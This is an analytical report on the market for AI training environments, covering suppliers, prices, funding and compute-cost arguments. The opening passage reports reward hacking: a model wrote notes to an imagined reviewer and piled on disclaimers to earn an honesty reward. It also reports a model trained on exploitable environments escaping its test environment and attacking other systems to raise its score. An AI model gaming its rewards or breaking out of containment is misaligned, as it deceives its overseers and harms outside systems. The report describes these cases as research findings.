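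A developer's usable supply therefore depends on how fast it can both build and review environments. At Anthropic that spring, review was slower than building. The company doesn't report how much its models would have improved with the paused environments, so it's unclear whether the limited supply was what held back training.

Bad environments can also do harm beyond wasting compute. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company later trained another model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to raise its score. The company's released models did not behave as badly. All 80 environments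 were chosen for their faults, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a small share of such environments would do in an ordinary training mixture.

Anthropic also thinks a major cause of such behaviour is environments that a model can't solve without cheating. An overly strict grader can therefore encourage cheating as well as waste rollouts, because if it rejects every honest solution but accepts a trick, only the trick earns a reward.

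## Interviews and market data: who builds environments and what they cost

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and companies that sell environments have much the same problem. Barber and Denain asked about this in interviews for Epoch AI early that year, holding calls with nine people and getting written answers from nine more. The interviewees worked at start-ups that build environments, at leading AI companies, and at "neolabs" (newer, smaller model developers).

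### What sellers and buyers say about quality

One founder said the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while scaling. Finding experts is fairly easy, the founder said, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A neolab researcher said that people who can oversee the work are also hard to find, and that contractors may secretly have a language model do their work. A task written by a model can still be useful, but a developer could have generated it for far less money.

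Writing good tasks doesn't require a background in AI research. Another founder thought domain knowledge and prompting skill mattered more, and one researcher thought a heavy user of Claude Code might know the limits of current models better than an AI researcher. The pool of possible task writers is therefore large, which fits the claim that the shortage is of people to manage and check them.

Several interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Meeting such a low threshold mainly shows that the task is possible. In groups of 16 rollouts, a task with a 2% pass rate produces a mix of successes and failures only 28% of the time, and a task with one success in 128 does so about 12% of the time. One person suggested buying a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks at 0% become solvable as the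 model improves. The same person suggested dropping tasks once they reach about 70%. A task at 70% still produces a mixed group almost every time, so a developer who drops it presumably has harder tasks to replace it.

Sellers often don't know how customers use their products. Most customers want environments for reinforcement learning, and one start-up employee estimated that such requests outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. But customers can also save successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. One founder said that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer this because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Another couldn't say how customers divided their use between reinforcement learning and imitation. Sellers are therefore a good source on how hard tasks are to build, but they can tell us little about how much those tasks improve a model.

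### What a task costs

Several interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. One founder said seven figures or more was common, while a neolab researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.

A $400,000 contract pays for 400 tasks at $1,000 each, about a quarter of the number Xiaomi used in a single training step for MiMo-V2.6. Even the cheapest tasks in the range cost about 4,000 times as much as a SWE-smith task with its bug report. Developers would be unlikely to pay that much for another inserted bug, so they presumably want tasks that automatic methods can't yet produce reliably, if at all.

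Much of the price pays for labour. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, passes about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on leaked financial documents. The news site ForkLog reports that nearly 10% of the contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earn more than $120 an hour. If two-thirds of a task's price goes to experts at $120 an hour, a $200 task pays for about one hour of work and a $2,000 task for about 11. The tasks in GDPval took an expert seven hours on average just to complete, so a similar task that also needs a rubric and a check by a second expert would probably be at the top of the price range or above it.

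Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so a task might sell for $2,000 to one developer or for $400 to $500 to each of several. A seller with four or five possible customers would need about that much to make up for the lost sales, so the premium doesn't have to reflect scarcity. Exclusive deals do make supply less efficient, because competitors can't use what one developer buys, and several suppliers may end up building nearly the same environment.

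An average price therefore can't show how scarce tasks are. Better evidence would be the price of comparable tasks over several years, with exclusive and non-exclusive sales listed separately. But the tasks would have to get harder as models improved, which would raise their prices even if the number of people able to write them stayed the same.

### Who builds them

Specialist start-ups are the newest kind of supplier. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel had counted more than 35, almost all at an early funding stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some build copies of websites, while others, such as Mechanize, focus on software engineering.

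Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing are older companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. Several of them began in recruitment. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire for it. Kourabi and Patel believe Surge's revenue is running at close to $1 billion a year.

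Developers also build environments themselves. This avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret, and for tasks in AI research they already employ the experts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". But Jennifer Li, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in outside suppliers, thinks the work is complex enough that developers will use such suppliers even as they build their own, according to Shafaq News' *AI race fuels $1B push for training environments*.

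The remaining sources are makers of workplace software, who can help build environments around their products, and open collections such as Prime Intellect's hub. Open environments are free, but every competitor can use them too, so a developer gains no lead by training on them.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google buy

Kourabi and Patel give the most detailed public account of the buyers, though they mark much of it as their own belief. They describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer that is often a new company's first customer, and think it works with more than a dozen environment suppliers. It offers them exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on building environments. They think Anthropic probably wants many suppliers to compete until environments become a cheap, standard product. An active market also attracts investors, whose money subsidises Anthropic's purchases. They believe that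 to manage so many suppliers, Anthropic has built a platform and requires suppliers in most domains to use particular sandbox software.

According to the same account, OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, because it runs many projects in parallel. It is building its own team to hire and manage experts, who work through an internal platform called Feather. This should let it buy more data for the same money. xAI has hired its own tutors from the start.

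Researchers on separate teams at Google DeepMind buy what their own projects need, mostly for coding and computer use. Kourabi and Patel think Google was still devoting relatively little compute to reinforcement learning and other post-training, which would also limit how many tasks it could use.

They also believe that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that such environments played a huge part in improving their models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They offer no comparison with a model trained without such environments. Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper local suppliers.

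If this picture of Anthropic is right, a large buyer can increase the supply of environments by financing new companies. But it can't increase its capacity to check them in the same way, and each new supplier gives the buyer's staff more environments to review.

### The billion-dollar figure

According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. This is the best-known number in the market, and it comes from *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*, an article on teaching models to use products such as Salesforce and Zendesk. ForkLog gives the figure as "up to $1 billion" and calls it a rumour. It is unclear how much Anthropic went on to spend.

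ForkLog also reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. These sums cover experts as well as environments, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

Both sums are small compared with the cost of compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. OpenAI's planned $1 billion for 2025 would therefore be about a tenth of its spending on research and development compute that year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute. That implies it spent about $10 billion on compute in three months, though much of that presumably went to serving customers.

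Spending of this size shows that developers want environments, but not that a shortage of them is limiting their models. A developer might spend a tenth as much on tasks as on compute because it already has enough tasks, or because it can't find more worth buying. Price and contract data aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because they don't measure how much the model would gain from more tasks or more compute.

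### Funding and acquisitions in 2026

Start-ups raised money from investors throughout the year. The Information reported in April that Fleet, a two-year-old company that copies popular applications, had been valued at $750 million. Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole firms with their code, support tickets, email and chat, raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, raised $30 million (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

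| Company | Speciality | Funding announced in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeptune | Copies of workplace software | $43 million, March | Shao |
| Patronus AI | Simulations for stress-testing agents | $50 million, June | Stanciuc |
| Bespoke Labs | Simulated firms | $40 million, July (includes an earlier round) | Dina |
| Halluminate | Finance | $30 million, October | Shao |
| Plato | Office jobs, rebuilt by people who do them | $16 million, October | Stanciuc |

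Some of this money comes from people who work for the customers. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested in Bespoke Labs, and Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, says researchers from the same three companies invested in his company. These employees know better than most investors what training requires, but they also stand to profit if their employers buy more environments.

Investors and sellers have been among the most vocal about the scarcity of environments. When Andreessen Horowitz led Deeptune's funding round, it called reinforcement learning both "the bottleneck and the unlock" for the next generation of AI in *Investing in Deeptune*. Four months later, Mercor announced that it would buy Deeptune, and Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* that the constraint had shifted to environments. By then, Deeptune had copied hundreds of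 business applications, and Mercor was already one of its customers.

Neither Mercor nor Deeptune disclosed the price. Foody had invested his own money in the same funding round, and he told Lazarus that a possible acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" (*AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, 2026). The two businesses complement each other because Mercor's experts write tasks and rubrics, while Deeptune builds the software in which agents attempt them. Mercor had also bought Sepal AI, a smaller maker of environments and benchmarks. Orrick announced that deal in February (*Mercor Acquires Sepal AI*, 2026).

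According to Shao, Scale AI wrote that same month that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments. This figure counts projects, which may differ greatly in size. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue at over $1.4 billion, but several developers largely stopped using it after its deal with Meta, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were buying. That left Scale with a much smaller business, so its mix of projects is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

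### What Mercor's accounts show

Mercor's finances are the best public measure of demand. The company had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from foundation model developers.

The $2 billion that Foody gave Lazarus in July is a run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The half-year total works out to about $1.2 billion a year. Both figures show very fast growth, but they cover everything Mercor sells to developers, including rubrics and evaluations, and they don't show how many environments it delivered.

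Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Scarcity of what Mercor sells could explain the rise, but so could greater efficiency or a shift towards selling more software and less labour. The margin is still far below that of a typical software company.

Foody's claims also need some checking. He told Lazarus that every frontier developer had expanded its business with Mercor since hackers stole company data in March. But 茄子 cites a *Wired* report that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor over the breach, and writes that the work hadn't resumed by late July.

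In November, Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The company now also wants to sell to ordinary businesses. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) expects these businesses to start from open models and train them further on their own work, at a fraction of what a frontier developer spends. Mercor has told investors that foundation model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If that happens, developers will have to compete with banks and manufacturers for the same experts. However, work for these businesses may also reveal kinds of work that no one has yet turned into tasks.

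### Halluminate and the doubling claim

Halluminate has nine employees. Wu told Shao that it is profitable, that four of the five leading US developers of closed models are paying customers, and that its annualized revenue, based on the latest quarter, has passed the mid-eight figures. That is around $50 million, or more than $5 million per employee, though the company also relies on outside finance experts.

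In August it published a benchmark of 88 tasks based on anonymised private equity deals. In one task, an agent had to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51%. Agents left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated instructions. A company that looks for finance tasks that frontier models can't do reliably can therefore still find plenty.

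Wu estimates that his company's environments have to roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for training frontier models. Inside the company, he calls this the "Moore's law of environments". Complexity can mean longer attempts, harder reasoning or more files.

Taken literally, Wu's estimate means growth by a factor of about 3 to 4 each year, or 8 to 16 over two years. If costs rose at the same rate, the successor to an environment that costs $100,000 to build today would cost at least $800,000 in two years. Costs may rise more slowly because a coding agent can add files and emails cheaply, though harder judgements still need an expert. Wu gives no unit for the estimate, and doubling the number of files in a task may not make it twice as hard.

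The claimed trend is plausible, since the training experiments showed that models outgrow fixed sets of tasks, and developers then need harder ones. But Halluminate sells those harder tasks, and Wu describes its ability to keep making them as its main intellectual property. The rate of doubling is Halluminate's own estimate, and no one outside the company has measured it.

### The case against entering the market

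The blogger andersonbcdefg advises would-be founders to think twice about building environments. The blogger accepts that developers pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of products like Salesforce, but argues that this won't last. Once a model has learned a skill, it can produce unlimited cheap examples of that skill, so the environment used to teach it loses nearly all its value. Developers likewise dropped the low-paid workers who used to write and rank chatbot conversations when models could do the work.

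A company can keep making new environments, as Halluminate does, but according to the post, the easy ones are running out. Copies of the obvious websites already exist, and if training on them transfers at all, another one will add little. Competition is also growing, because unemployed computer science graduates can build such copies with coding agents, and some environments are free in open collections. The author had added a couple of games to one such collection with Claude's help.

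On this view, only the staffing business, which finds experts and puts them to work, has much chance of lasting, and even that can collapse quickly, as Scale AI's did. But Scale's customers left for its competitors because of who had invested in it, so its fall shows the risk of depending on a few buyers more than it suggests weak demand.

Environments may also keep more of their value than the post suggests, because developers can reuse copied software with harder tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers also feed recordings of earlier attempts back into training.

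The post's argument about profits also applies to supply. If almost anyone can build a simple environment, simple environments won't stay scarce for long. The author expects developers to need something more like a realistic simulator of heart surgery, which takes rare expertise to build and even more to grade. New companies can enter the market within months when there is money to be made, as they did in 2025 and 2026, but training more surgeons takes longer.

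## Calculations and trend arguments: is supply the binding limit?

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize tried to estimate how much it would make sense for developers to pay for a task, based on the cost of the compute a model uses when it trains on that task. Market prices show only what developers currently pay.

### The compute behind one task

They started with the length of a rollout. Attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks averaged about 20,000 tokens, and in their experience attempts at the newest training tasks averaged about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed lengths growing about fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They valued compute at $15 per million tokens, the price of output from xAI's Grok 4, because a developer that uses its chips for training can't sell the same capacity to customers. With 64 rollouts per group, using a task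 in one training run costs

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Developers usually reuse a task in several research and production runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400.

For the 100,000-token rollouts used at the time, the same calculation gives $96 per run and $480 over five runs. Erdil and colleagues therefore thought that paying much less than about $500 per task was already inefficient. A developer can save a few hundred dollars by buying a cheaper task, but if the task teaches the model little, most of the compute is wasted.

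### Other assumptions

Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported groups of 16. Compute also costs a developer less than the list price. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research writes in a comment under his post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that the list price can easily be three times the cost, which would put the cost near $5 per million tokens. Rollouts may also have grown more slowly than predicted, since MiMo-V2.6's rollouts average only about 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.

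| Tokens per rollout | Rollouts | Price per million tokens | One run | Five runs | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 64 | $15 | $480 | $2,400 | $9,600 |
| 500,000 | 16 | $15 | $120 | $600 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | 64 | $5 | $160 | $800 | $3,200 |
| 500,000 | 16 | $5 | $40 | $200 | $800 |
| 130,000 | 16 | $5 | about $10 | about $52 | about $208 |

The right price depends on the developer. One with customers waiting for capacity gives up $15 per million tokens, while one with idle chips gives up much less. The rows at $5 also understate total cost because they leave out weight updates and grading, which made up over half of Xiaomi's bill for its larger model.

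Some tasks cost far more than the average. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per attempt on *OSWorld 2.0*, and at that price five runs with groups of 16 (80 attempts) would cost almost $6,000.

More reuse makes a good task worth more but also reduces the number of tasks a developer needs. Tasks become less useful for training as models improve, so twenty uses is realistic only for tasks that start out very hard or that a developer can make harder.

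### Can compute make up for poor tasks?

Even if tasks and compute are complements, as Erdil and colleagues assume, how much a developer should pay for a task depends on how much extra spending improves it.

A simple model makes this clearer. Let s be the amount spent on making a task and k the compute spent on using it. Suppose that what the model learns from the task is proportional to s^a, where a is between 0 and 1. On a fixed budget, the number of tasks a developer can afford is proportional to 1/(s + k), so total learning is proportional to s^a/(s + k). This is highest when

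s = a·k / (1 − a)

If a is 0.5, doubling the spending on a task raises what the model learns from it by 41%, and the developer should spend as much on the task as on the compute, which is $2,400 in Mechanize's example. If a is 0.1, doubling the spending adds only 7%, and the developer should spend about $267 on the task, or about $22 if the compute costs $200 instead of $2,400.

For any value of a, the best price rises in proportion to the compute per task, as Erdil and colleagues predict. But they don't measure a, and it probably varies a lot between domains. Extra spending on SWE-smith's inserted bugs brought very little benefit, while paying a second lawyer to check a legal advice rubric might greatly improve the rubric.

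Developers can also use more compute to make up for a lack of better tasks. They can run many attempts at each task to find and discard broken ones, or train on larger groups of attempts per task, as NVIDIA did when it restarted training on a saturated model with 512 rollouts per task. To the extent this works, a shortage of good tasks makes training more expensive but doesn't stop it, and a developer may do better to buy cheap tasks and filter them heavily.

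More compute on existing tasks doesn't always make up for a lack of new ones. In the RLVE experiments, it improved a saturated model far less than new environments did. More sampling on a bug-fixing task also won't teach a model tax law.

The calculation is also about how to divide a budget, not whether tasks are scarce. If a developer can buy as many good tasks as it wants for a few thousand dollars each, tasks are a large expense but not a binding limit.

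### The forecast and later prices

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, developers would probably spend a few thousand dollars per task when training their flagship models. They expected developers to rely less on procedural generation and low-paid contractors, and more on full-time experts who spend months building knowledge of a subject.

By early 2026, task prices hadn't risen to $2,400. The usual range that Barber and Denain heard in interviews, $200 to $2,000, has a geometric mean of about $630, roughly a quarter of that figure. The interviews took place about six months before the forecast's target date, so prices may have risen since. Greenblatt had thought the forecast was perhaps ten or more times too high for the average environment. On these figures, he was closer than the forecast about the average, though his correction looks somewhat too large for tasks that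 developers buy. Barber and Denain also cite $2,400 as what developers already spend on compute per task, although Erdil and colleagues had projected that figure for a year ahead.

Some tasks, including Mechanize's own, do cost what Mechanize predicted. Mechanize says one engineer usually takes about a week to make a task. Coding agents write most of the code, while the engineer spends most of the time making the grader fair and reliable and checking that models fail because they lack an ability, not because the task is flawed. Mechanize's job advertisement *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer* offers $300,000 a year, or about $6,000 in salary per task, so the company presumably charges more than that or sells each task to several customers.

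The prediction about procedural generation has been less accurate. DeepSeek and Xiaomi both expanded automatic production in 2026, and tasks that cost cents bring the average cost per task far below any figure in the interviews. Developers seem to be buying expensive tasks for work that automatic methods handle badly and producing cheap ones in bulk.

### What a billion dollars would buy

Greenblatt's own estimate of compute is much lower. He guesses that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 of them, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize assumes 64 rollouts for each of five uses, or 320 in total, which is within his range. The disagreement is therefore about the cost of each rollout, since Mechanize's assumptions imply $7.50. When a reader pointed this out, Greenblatt replied that many training tasks are smaller and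 need less reasoning, and that list prices exceed costs. He accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest tasks.

A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog thought the estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100. The reader assumed 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 rollouts. But a single task would get all 10,000 only if the developer used it alone at every step. In an ordinary run, each step covers many tasks, and most tasks appear only a few times.

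Greenblatt also guesses that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic perhaps $6 billion. He thinks it would be reasonable to spend 5% of such a budget on environments, which could easily come to a billion dollars. The table shows what a billion dollars would buy at three prices. The last column, which isn't part of his estimate, uses MiMo-V2.6's 1,568 tasks per training step.

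| Price of each | Number for $1 billion | Steps before repeating a task |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | about 6,400 |
| $1,000 | 1 million | about 640 |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | about 64 |

Money therefore doesn't seem to limit the number of tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a 2026 blog post, argues that no one can label thousands more tasks by hand for every domain. That is true for a university laboratory, but at $1,000 each, 5,000 tasks in a new domain would cost a frontier developer only $5 million.

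Labour is harder to find. If each $10,000 task took one engineer a week, 100,000 tasks would occupy about 2,000 engineers for a year, while Mechanize has around 35 staff. Greenblatt expects developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on reinforcement learning compute, because spending on environments is hard to scale up quickly and effectively, whereas an industry already exists to supply compute. If he is right, that ratio reflects how slowly supply can grow as well as how much developers value tasks.

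### Better environments and the existing trend

Greenblatt wrote his post soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, to answer people who expected a sudden jump in ability. They thought developers had scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments and would soon have good ones. Greenblatt argued that better environments probably already accounted for a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so extending that trend assumes developers will keep improving them. Better environments can therefore keep progress on the trend without raising it above the trend.

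He thinks steady trends in AI usually come from many advances that each feel like a breakthrough inside the company that makes them but together produce a fairly straight line, and that progress would slow without them. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that massively broke the trend: large-scale deep learning, beginning with the image classifier AlexNet, and possibly the scaling up of pretraining, beginning with GPT-1.

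Greenblatt, discussing badly managed training runs, estimates that even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress. At that rate, environments that doubled the efficiency of a whole training run would be worth about three months.

Greenblatt addresses the possibility that developers had hardly begun to improve their environments by 2025, so that most of the benefit was still to come. He argues that the people and money for this work would have to come from other projects that were nearly as useful. He accepts that progress would be faster than the trend if environments were both neglected and a much better investment than anything else, but he sees little public evidence for this.

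Some of his readers weren't convinced. One noted that OpenAI's rivals had taken one and a half to two years or more to match its early chatbots. He or she expected a similar delay before developers did reinforcement learning well, in 2026 or 2027, so the trend up to 2025 would include only part of its benefit. Another doubted that companies short of staff and of chances to test ideas had already found the best use of their resources.

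A third reader objected that the trend itself is noisy, covers only about two years, and doesn't measure what people care about most. Greenblatt relies on measurements by METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled human would need.

Greenblatt's argument is a good reason not to expect a sudden leap from better environments alone, but it doesn't show that supply is unimportant. If better environments help sustain the trend, a developer that can no longer improve them will fall below it unless something else makes up the difference.

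### Models that build their own environments

A sudden change could also come if models became able to build good environments without much help. Developers could then turn compute directly into tasks, and each new model might build better environments for its successor. Greenblatt agreed that this loop could accelerate progress, but he expected the effect to build up gradually, because models can help people build mediocre environments before they can build good ones alone.

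In a footnote, he roughly estimates what full automation would require, with people only making suggestions and the model doing the rest. He guesses that human engineers take a few days to build a good new class of environment, so a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. In 2025, he expected models to reach this level in about three years.

It is hard to check whether current models have reached that level. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR said in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Testing the environments a model creates would be more useful. The model would have passed a meaningful threshold if it could create environments with new rules without human correction, and if training on them improved its successor about as much as training on the best human work.

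The evidence so far fits a gradual shift from people to models in building tasks. Automatic pipelines already produce coding tasks in bulk, but DeepSeek considers its own models far from perfect at building tasks, and people still had to write RLVE's environments. At Mechanize, agents now do most of the coding, yet a task still takes about a week because a person has to find out what is wrong with it.

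Patronus AI claims to have gone further, according to Inc. Russia, by building its environments entirely automatically, without human labellers. The company focuses on software and finance tasks whose results can be checked objectively, and its co-founder Anand Kannappan says tasks without such results are the next priority. The article includes no error rate for the environments and no comparison with ones built by people.

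Even a model that builds environments well may not end a shortage. If people still had to review the environments, cheaper building would only lengthen a review backlog like Anthropic's.

### Buying skills one at a time

Dwarkesh Patel draws a different conclusion from the trade in environments. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that a supply chain exists to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, while people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

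Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a type of immune cell or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that the slides vary with how her laboratory prepares them, and that building a separate training process for every small task in every workplace would cost more than it saved.

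Some people who expect rapid progress say developers only need to train an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn better. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem. He also argues that an AI researcher doesn't need to make consultants' slides, so developers that pay to train models on that task must expect them to generalise poorly.

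Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, made a similar point in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Sutskever and Patel both expect a second student, who does well after practising for only 100 hours, to have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models generalise far worse than people, and that this matters more than the choice of environments.

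Two people who sell environments partly agree. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who is responsible for environments at Scale AI, says there is proof of some generalisation but that it has "fundamental limitations". He expects developers' models to diverge as each company chooses which work to train on. Jerry Wu of Halluminate told Shao that simulating a banker's work is fundamentally different from simulating a software engineer's. Both men have a commercial interest in this view, since a model that generalised well would need fewer environments.

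The published experiments also give Patel some support, since small agents gained little outside the environments where they trained. But a developer may pay to teach a model a skill it could have learned another way, just as employers pay for software courses because they are quicker than leaving staff to work things out for themselves. A developer can teach a model a common tool once for millions of users, and Patel accepts that this makes sense for browsers and terminals.

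The RLVE experiments suggest that training on many environments may also improve generalisation. It would help to know whether models trained in more environments also learn a new company's tools faster when deployed there, without further training.

If Patel and Sutskever are right, demand for environments has no natural end, because there is always another skill to teach. More environments would still help, but less than a better way of learning would. The supply of tasks would be a limit only because models need so many of them.

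### What progress in 2026 can show

Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicted that a lack of realistic environments would soon "severely" limit reinforcement learning. If that meant coding ability would stall, the prediction was wrong, given how much DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's latest models improved at software engineering. But developers worked hard to build more environments during this time, which may have prevented a shortage.

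Fast progress doesn't show that tasks were plentiful. A developer short of good tasks can still improve its models every month, and there is no public record of how much faster it would have improved with more. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and they attribute 18 months of gains to post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning. The shared base model largely rules out new pretraining as the cause. But OpenAI was also buying large amounts of training data over the same period, so we can't tell from its results how much of the improvement came from tasks and how much from compute.

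Slow progress would be just as hard to interpret. Dwarkesh Patel cites an estimate by Toby Ord that total compute for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. If extra compute does so little, the cause could be a shortage of tasks or the learning method. A reply published by Epoch AI argues that the data behind such estimates are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 for security reasons, which could slow progress regardless of how many tasks they had.

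Benchmark scores may not show a shortage of environments at all. Sutskever suspects that developers take ideas for new environments from the tests they want to do well on, perhaps without meaning to. If so, scores would rise fastest where developers had built the most environments, and would not cover kinds of work that no one had turned into either a test or an environment. He thinks this could help explain why models do so well on difficult tests but, when asked to fix a bug, sometimes introduce a second one and then bring back the first.
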